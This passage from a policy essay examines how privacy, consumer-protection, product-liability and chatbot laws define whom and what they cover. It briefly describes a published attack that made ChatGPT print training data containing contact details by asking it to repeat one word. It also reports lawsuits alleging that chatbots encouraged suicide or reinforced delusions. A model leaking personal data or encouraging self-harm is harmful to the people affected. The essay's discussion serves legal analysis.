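A law triggered by whose data a company uses works only if someone can tell when data is about a person. HIPAA has a fairly mechanical test for this, which lets an organization remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates of birth and most of the ZIP code, and treat the remaining data as anonymous unless it actually knows that someone could still identify the patient.

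A simple calculation shows why dates and ZIP codes are on the list. Take a ZIP code with 25,000 residents whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that a given resident shares a combination with nobody else is about

e^(−25,000/58,400) ≈ 0.65

About 65% of the residents would be unique. If the record gives only birth year, sex and a three-digit ZIP area of 500,000 people, about 500,000 / 160 = 3,125 people match it.

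Under the GDPR, which has no such list, data is personal if anyone could identify the person using means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The law therefore covers more data as identification gets easier, without being amended. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could match pseudonymous online accounts to the people behind them far more often than older methods could. A collection of forum posts that was anonymous in 2018 may now be personal data without its owner realizing it.

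AI models make the test even harder to apply because they store what they learn as billions of numbers rather than as records. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model therefore contains no personal data. The EDPB disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, issued that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data from it directly or to obtain it by asking the model questions, intentionally or not. Regulators have to decide this model by model. The developer can help its case by showing how it filtered the training data and how well the model resisted known attacks.

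Hamburg's argument is hard to reconcile with the personal data that researchers have extracted from such models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries. Before anyone knew of this attack, a regulator might reasonably have judged extraction very unlikely.

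The EDPB's approach therefore makes a rule about whose data is used depend on a test of what the model can do. A failed attempt to extract personal data doesn't prove that a model is anonymous, just as a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The result also has limited effect, because the GDPR still covers the personal data used to train an anonymous model and any personal data in its users' conversations.

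### The dispute over who must be able to identify someone

On September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whose ability to identify people counts. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money when Banco Popular collapsed. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, but kept the key to the codes. It hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

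The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. If Deloitte couldn't find out who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data in its hands. But the Board still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty arose when the Board collected their comments, and the Board knew who they were.

Two months later the Commission proposed writing part of this ruling into the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, whether data counted as personal would have depended on whether the specific entity could identify the person by the means it was likely to use. The trigger would then have depended partly on which company held the data, not just on the data itself. A company could, for example, have moved coded data to a subsidiary without the key and argued that the subsidiary held no personal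 data.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change. They say in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement that it goes beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they also complained that the proposal codified a single element of one ruling without its context.

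The Commission's side has a real case, because a university that receives coded brain scans and cannot get the key gains little by treating them exactly as the hospital must. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes regulators for having already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". But the *SRB* ruling already gives such a university an argument for treating the scans differently, without changing the hospital's duties.

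The member states sided with the regulators. The Council of the EU's first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from February, and the Council's final position of October 21 keeps the existing definition. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that this position also adds standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. A Council paper describes a possible new Article 29a that would move the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's recitals into its binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on how to apply it. The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, so the definition could still change.

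The Council did less to protect the duties. noyb's *AI* (2026), by an Austrian privacy campaign group, objects to another article in the same text. The article would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, so they could train models on old chats and social media posts without asking consent. The Council's text refers to people's existing right to object in some cases, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. If noyb reads the article correctly, the GDPR would still cover AI training but restrict it much less.

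### Scores on the four-part test

| Trigger | Reaches the intended cases? | Leaves others alone? | Works without a new statute? | Can courts apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 Directive: equipment in a member state | Mostly, once regulators counted visitors' computers | No | No; the GDPR replaced it | With difficulty |
| GDPR: people in the Union | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, so far | Yes, though enforcement abroad is hard |
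| GDPR: data about an identifiable person | Yes | Doubtful, and less so as identification gets easier | Yes, so far | With difficulty |
| COPPA: child-directed service or actual knowledge | Partly | Yes | Partly; the FTC can't change the knowledge standard | Yes |
| HIPAA: listed health organizations | No, for most apps | Yes | No | Yes |

COPPA and HIPAA do well in the last column because they rely on facts that are fairly easy to prove, such as whether a company is a health insurer. But relying on those facts also leaves out general-audience services and health apps. By contrast, the GDPR's definition of personal data covers almost all information about people, but even regulators disagree about whether it covers a language model. One possible compromise is to adapt HIPAA's rule on anonymous data, which lets a company rely on a fixed list of steps until it learns that they no longer work.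 For AI models, the steps could be tests against specified extraction attacks, and a regulator would have to add new attacks as researchers found them.

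## Consumer protection and product liability

The GDPR has been in force for only eight years, whereas American courts still apply consumer protection and product liability rules from 1916, 1938 and 1970. The parts of these rules that describe whom they protect have needed little revision as products changed, and most disputes have arisen from how the rules describe products and suppliers.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

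When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, section 5 of the FTC Act banned only "unfair methods of competition". The agency used it against Raladam, a company that advertised a thyroid-based obesity remedy as safe. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled for the company because the FTC hadn't shown that the advertising hurt a competitor, and harm to the people taking the remedy wasn't enough. Congress responded in 1938 by also banning "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC protect consumers directly.

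Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If a company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

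Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The injured people don't have to be the company's customers. In 2021 the FTC acted against SpyFone, whose app let buyers secretly track other people's phones, and banned it from the surveillance business.

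Most of the FTC's recent AI cases are about false advertising. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate in tests. The final order, from August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence for such claims. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 under an order the same year. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total over claims that they offered an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service.

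These were easy cases for a 1938 law because a false claim about an AI detector is much like a false claim about a pill. It is harder to decide when a chatbot that works as its maker claims is unfair. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teens. Such inquiries usually end in a staff report, often years later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in June that the study was still forthcoming and that the FTC's chairman had signaled a cautious approach to enforcement.

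Section 5 of the FTC Act protects consumers of every age, but the FTC decides whose problems to investigate. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote about older users and cited dementia and slower mental processing as effects of aging.

### Credit reports and algorithmic screening

Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies to information about a person depends partly on how the information will be used. Information that a consumer reporting agency passes on is a "consumer report" if it bears on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life and is used, or expected to be used, to help decide whether that person can get credit, insurance, a job or certain other things.

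The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. An employer needs the applicant's permission to get a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

The definition also fits software, though Congress had paper files in mind. In 2012 Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges over online profiles it had marketed to recruiters, which drew partly on social networks. Spokeo had changed its terms to say that it wasn't a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC didn't consider this enough. In 2018 RealPage paid $3 million over its tenant-screening software. According to the FTC, the software could link an applicant to a criminal record if the surname matched exactly and a first name, middle name or birth date matched roughly.

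In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares responsibility for the Act, advised that algorithmic scores used in hiring and promotion could be consumer reports. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but people can still sue under the Act. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, arguing that its scores are consumer reports and that the applicants had no chance to see or correct them. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

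The weakness of FCRA's trigger is that a company's duties depend on who supplied the score, even when the decision affects the person in the same way. Suppose two retailers reject the same woman because a model gives her a low score. The first bought the score from a company that compiles data on applicants, so it must show her the report before rejecting her. The second ran its own model on her application, so it has no duties under the Act. She has no right under FCRA to see that score because no outside agency supplied a report.

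### From the buyer to the bystander

For much of the 19th century, someone hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver who was injured when his coach broke down sued the contractor responsible for it. An English court rejected his claim because the contractor had made its agreement with the Postmaster General, not the driver. American courts made exceptions for products they considered inherently dangerous, such as poisons.

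Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Buick argued that a car wasn't inherently dangerous, as poison is, and that it had sold nothing to MacPherson.

New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson in 1916. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a product is dangerous if careless manufacture is reasonably certain to put lives at risk. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again, it owes those people a duty of care even without a contract. He wrote that the older rule about imminent danger could apply to new kinds of products because "the things subject to the principle do change".

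*MacPherson v. Buick* still required proof of carelessness. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published section 402A of its *Restatement of Torts*, which set out a rule of strict liability. Under this rule, a business that sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition is liable for the physical harm the product causes to a user or consumer, even if the business took every possible care. Most states adopted the rule in some form.

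Section 402A left open whether bystanders could sue. In *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), a case about a pedestrian killed by a reversing road grader, Florida's supreme court decided that they could if the maker should have foreseen the danger to them. The pedestrian couldn't have inspected the machine or chosen a safer one. Courts extended this protection to new groups of people over 60 years without a new statute, a better record than that of any technical trigger in earlier sections. But this took many lawsuits, and the results differed from state to state.

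### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book wasn't a product but suggested that software might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over the murder of her son by a man released from custody after an algorithm assessed his risk. The Third Circuit held that the algorithm wasn't a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

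In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of talking to the app's chatbots. The judge also declined, at that early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

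Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as extending to chatbots an approach that courts developed for social media. Under that approach, courts look at how a platform works rather than whether it is software. This is harder to do for a chatbot. An age check is clearly separate from a conversation, but a tendency to agree with the user is both a result of the developer's training and part of what the model writes. In another case, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

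No higher court ruled on the issue in the Florida case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

### The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

Europe has settled much of this question by statute. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that defined products as movable goods and electricity, which left it unclear whether software counted. The new definition includes software, and the new rules will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. A chatbot released before then will stay under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it.

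*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) confirms that the directive covers AI systems and software used online. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after release if it still controls the product, for example through updates.

Information alone is still not a product, and this may cause disputes. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gives the same advice, the injured person can now argue that the software is defective, and the company can reply that the complaint is about information rather than software.

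Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September of that year. The bill would make AI systems products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. It defines design to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't easily argue that a harmful tendency was not part of the design just because nobody had intended it.

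| | Section 402A (1965) | EU directive | AI LEAD Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Courts disagree | Included, with an exception for noncommercial open-source software | Included if it is an "artificial intelligence system" |
| Who can claim | Users and consumers; many courts added bystanders | Any injured individual | Any person, including a company |
| Harm | Physical injury and property damage | Injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to nonbusiness property and data | Also financial and reputational injury and emotional distress |
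| Help with proof | Depends on state law | Courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect or causation | Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the circumstances |

The bill defines AI very broadly. The definition includes software that facilitates recommendations by "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)", so a spreadsheet that suggests when to reorder office supplies would probably qualify. This breadth matters less in a liability law than in a licensing law, because the spreadsheet's maker would be liable only if it harmed someone.

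The Transparency Coalition, which supports the AI LEAD Act, argues in a statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that product liability and consumer protection law have covered everything from car brakes to aspirin for over 120 years. The National Law Review questions whether it is fair for the bill to apply to harm that occurred before it became law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

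### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Product liability suits over AI are going ahead without action from Congress. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion that led to the order. Of the eight cases it discusses, five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the group.

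The family of Adam Raine, who was 16, argues in part that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). This test is much older than chatbots.

Other suits concern people who were not talking to a chatbot themselves. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court, and both claim strict liability and negligence. In April a federal judge refused to halt his estate's case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

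Like the pedestrian in *West v. Caterpillar*, the mother couldn't have protected herself by using the product more carefully. But her death, unlike the pedestrian's, depended on another person's decision to kill. OpenAI relies on a similar point in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the courts accept this defense broadly, product liability will protect chatbot users much better than their victims.

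The law professor Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like the one in Garcia's case may give plaintiffs false hope. He also thinks their lawyers could instead "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". So far the courts have mostly decided that claims can proceed, which is weak evidence of how many will succeed at trial.

### Vague standards and limited enforcement

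A standard broad enough to cover any product gives companies little warning of what it forbids. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that *The Washington Post* said this would make the agency a "great national nanny". Congress barred the FTC from basing the rule on unfairness, and later wrote the three-part test into the Act to prevent similar overreach.

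Companies can also learn from earlier cases. After hackers broke into its systems three times, the hotel group Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what data security the law required. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in 2015. It held that Wyndham needed only fair notice that a court might find its practices unfair, and that it certainly had that notice after the second attack.

Case-by-case enforcement gives companies less guidance when the agency changes its position. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed customer reviews from very little input. A year later, under new leadership, it canceled the resulting order, saying the complaint had not met the Act's requirements and the order burdened innovation. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's would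 risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could therefore face a deception claim for following a state's AI law.

Enforcement of section 5 is also limited. The FTC has fewer employees than it had in 1980, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the FTC had most often used to recover consumers' money. Individuals can't sue under section 5.

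State laws reduce the reliance on a federal agency's budget, since every state has its own consumer protection statute and many allow private suits. The Fair Credit Reporting Act depends even less on an agency's budget. A person can recover $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a financial loss, so a class action for 100,000 rejected applicants could be worth $10 million to $100 million. Federal courts still require each applicant to show some real injury.

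### Late remedies and proof of causation

Most of these lawsuits begin after someone has been hurt, but courts can sometimes act earlier. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court to protect her from an alleged stalker who used ChatGPT. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

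Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a much broader order, which would stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks that even if the suit fails, it will give other plaintiffs a playbook and show lawmakers which problems they might address. A judge who granted the request would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, the kind of technical judgment that capability tests make difficult.

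Plaintiffs seeking damages must also prove that the product probably caused the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 in 100,000 people in some group would die by suicide in a year, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises the rate to 30. The probability that the chatbot caused any one heavy user's death is then

(30 − 20) / 30 ≈ 33%

There would be 300 deaths among a million heavy users, about 100 of them caused by the chatbot. No family could meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" with these statistics alone, because the probability that the chatbot caused any particular death would be only about 33%. If the rate rose to 50 deaths per 100,000 users instead, the chatbot would have caused about 300 of 500 deaths. The probability would then be about 60%, and all 500 families could meet the standard, including the 200 whose relatives would have died anyway.

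Chat logs can help prove causation by showing what a particular person asked, what the model replied and what the person did next. Some cases also involve a more direct physical cause. In one suit, parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The EU directive lets a court presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the injured person shows that the link is likely. That would help a family whose logs suggest a link, but probably not one with only the 33% figure.

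A company may be unable to pay even a plaintiff who proves everything. Character.AI's maker is in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale of its business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They worry that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue a company that deploys a product if the developer is insolvent, but this wouldn't help when the same company develops and deploys it. In Garcia's case, the judge also allowed claims against Google as an alleged supplier of components, so a wealthier company might have had to pay if the case had gone to trial.

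## AI rules triggered by who uses a system or is judged by it

The woman in the previous section had no rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because the retailer rejected her using its own model, not a score from an outside agency. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will give people in her position some rights. Other new laws protect chatbot users before anyone has to sue over an injury. All these laws are meant to protect particular people, but most also define the technology they cover, and much of the debate is about those definitions.

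### Which chatbots the laws cover

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Anyone who makes such a chatbot available to users in California must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties apply whatever the user's age.

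Operators have extra duties to users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The words "capable of" make SB 243's trigger partly a capability trigger. A general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations can sustain a relationship even if its maker never advertised it as a companion. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but someone might use the same assistant to make a spreadsheet and to talk about a breakup. The law therefore probably covers many general-purpose assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* treats this as less certain,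 because coverage may depend on how people interpret words like "sustained".

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. According to WaTech (2025), Washington State's technology agency, AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered past sessions to personalize its responses, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. Tech Policy Press's *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of an industry group, who wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool that did not fit the definition.

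The definition was also too narrow. It required all three features, so a company could have avoided it by removing the unprompted questions, even though a lonely teenager who starts every conversation herself might have become just as attached to that version.

Twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* finds the broadest definitions in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Their laws cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it is designed to form relationships.

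A broad definition can still have large exceptions. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that five of the six state bills it examined exempted chatbots built into another service. Under such an exemption, a bill's protections would cover a child using a stand-alone chatbot app but not a child using the same model inside a social media app. The exemption could have benefited Meta and Google, and Google publicly supported three of the six bills. In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were still seeking exemptions for some of their key products.

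The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban minors from using AI companions. The original bill required accounts and age checks for nearly every open-ended chatbot, but the version reported from committee in May 2026 requires them only for companions. The committee also changed the definition of a companion, which now depends mostly on how the chatbot behaves toward the user rather than on what it was designed to encourage.

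Under the committee's version, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures". The second is that it presents a persistent character and claims to be something like a sentient being or a fictional character. Like the robocall law's "artificial voice", this definition mostly describes what a person experiences. But an ordinary assistant that responds warmly to a student's account of a breakup might qualify, and its maker would then have to check every user's age or make the assistant less warm.

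| Law or bill | Chatbots covered by the rules for minors | What triggers those rules | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Operator knows the user is a minor | Probably many |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Designed to simulate companionship, friendship or therapy | An age check on users of nearly all chatbots | Age checks for all; ban only if designed as companions |
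| GUARD Act, committee version | Simulate a relationship or emotional interaction | An age check on users of companions | Only if they behave like companions |

### Knowing that a user is a minor

SB 243's extra protections have the same weakness as COPPA's actual-knowledge standard, which is that the operator has no duty to find out who is a minor. Some of the bills Transformer examined had similar limits. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's applied to an "account holder who is a minor", which could leave out a child using a free chatbot without an account.

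Software that estimates age makes it harder to say what a company knows. In January 2026, OpenAI began using behavior and account information to predict which ChatGPT users were under 18. If such a system estimates an 80% chance that a user is a minor, courts could reasonably disagree about whether the operator "knows" the user is a minor. A company that never estimates its users' ages can more easily argue that it didn't know.

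California's Digital Age Assurance Act should narrow this gap from 2027, because operating systems will have to give app developers each user's age range. The GUARD Act would avoid the question by requiring every user of a companion to prove they are an adult. Companies could rely on an identity document, or on age information that a bank, app store or operating system had taken from one. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would also have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check.

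The trigger would still depend partly on the result of an age check, not only on the person's age. The ban applies when the check "determines that an individual is a minor", so if a 15-year-old passed a company's proper check with a parent's credit card, the company would probably not violate the ban.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, although civil liberties and privacy groups objected to its broad language, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

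### The privacy cost of age checks

Suppose a companion service has 20 million users, 2 million of them minors. Under the GUARD Act, the 18 million adults would have to prove their age so that the company could exclude the minors.

A company could collect less data by estimating everyone's age from behavior and asking for proof only from people who seem young. If a service had 18 million adult users and 2 million minors, and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the adults and missed 10% of the minors, 900,000 adults would still have to prove their age and 200,000 minors would be treated as adults. The company would also have to analyze everyone's behavior, which itself intrudes on their privacy.

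Age checks also create records worth stealing. In October 2025, the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Some users had submitted the documents to appeal decisions about their age. The GUARD Act would limit how much data companies collect, how long they keep it and whom they share it with, but hackers could still steal the data companies hold.

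In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks and bans copy methods that have failed on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and narrower safeguards. But parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't know about the chatbot.

Legislators can avoid some of this burden by protecting users of every age. SB 243's suicide protocol covers all users, so operators can follow it without collecting birth dates. The lawsuits in the previous section suggest that adults are also at risk. Operators would need to know users' ages to follow a ban on sexual role-play, unless legislators were willing to apply it to adults too.

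### Colorado's two laws on automated decisions

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI used to make important decisions about people. It covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about such things as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and many that used these systems also had to run risk-management programs and write impact assessments.

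Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations", and legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so there is no record of how companies would have complied with it.

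The new law drops the impact assessments and focuses on notices, explanations and human review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the removal of the assessments to concerns about overregulation. The law will apply from January 1, 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

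Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology". The new term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The law applies when the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. This wording is nearly technology-neutral, so both a credit formula from the 1980s and a language model could qualify.

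The exclusions are more technical. One covers spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. Suppose an employer adds up applicants' points for experience and test results. The law may not apply if a manager calculates the totals in a spreadsheet and interprets them, but it probably applies if a web application uses the same formula to rank the applicants.

Another exclusion covers chatbots that provide information or generate content, but only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits using them for such decisions. An employer that pastes 50 résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five probably can't rely on this exclusion, because the employer intends to use the output in hiring. The chatbot's developer is better protected, because the law limits a developer's duties and liability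 to uses the developer intended or marketed.

The law also excludes some companies by type. It lists health care as a covered area but exempts most decisions by organizations that HIPAA covers, apart from employment decisions. A person may therefore have fewer rights as a hospital patient than as an applicant for a job there.

### A rejected applicant in Colorado and California

California's privacy regulator has written its own rules on automated decisions, which also start to apply on January 1, 2027. Suppose a company uses software to score 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor's job, and a recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring ones. One applicant ranks 180th, so nobody opens her application, and the company rejects her in February 2027. The table shows what would happen if she and the company were in Colorado or in California. It is based on the Colorado statute and the comparison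 in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

| Question | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the employer? | Yes, whatever its size | Only a business with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Does it cover the software? | Yes; the ranking affected the outcome | Probably; no human considered her application |
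| What must the employer tell her beforehand? | That it uses such software; a prominent public notice is enough | How the software works, and her rights to information and to opt out where available |
| What can she learn afterward? | Within 30 days, the software's role in the decision; more on request | On request, the software's purpose, its output about her and how the employer used it |
| Can she get a human decision? | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | By opting out or appealing, unless an exception for hiring tools applies |

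Suppose the software wrongly recorded that she had two years of experience instead of seven. In Colorado she could have the company correct the error, and she could ask for a trained person to reconsider the decision. She couldn't demand that the company correct the score itself. California's privacy law has a general right to correct personal data, but the new rules don't mention it in this context.

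California's exception for hiring tools may leave a job applicant unable to opt out or appeal. It covers software that an employer uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Employers are likely to claim that most hiring software meets these conditions.

If the recruiter instead reads all 400 applications alongside the scores, understands what the scores mean and can overrule them, California's rules no longer apply, because they cover only decisions made without this kind of human involvement. Colorado's law can still apply if the score affected the outcome. California's approach is easier for employers to administer, but it can fail to cover an applicant whose reviewer could overrule the software but almost never did.

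The EU's GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores, while banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. The ruling stopped companies from avoiding the law simply by having one company produce the score and another make the decision, but courts still have to decide how much a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply.

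### When software influences a decision

Colorado's law has the same difficulty. Under it, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. Draft rules from October 2026 would presume material influence whenever the output concerned the person being judged, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it.

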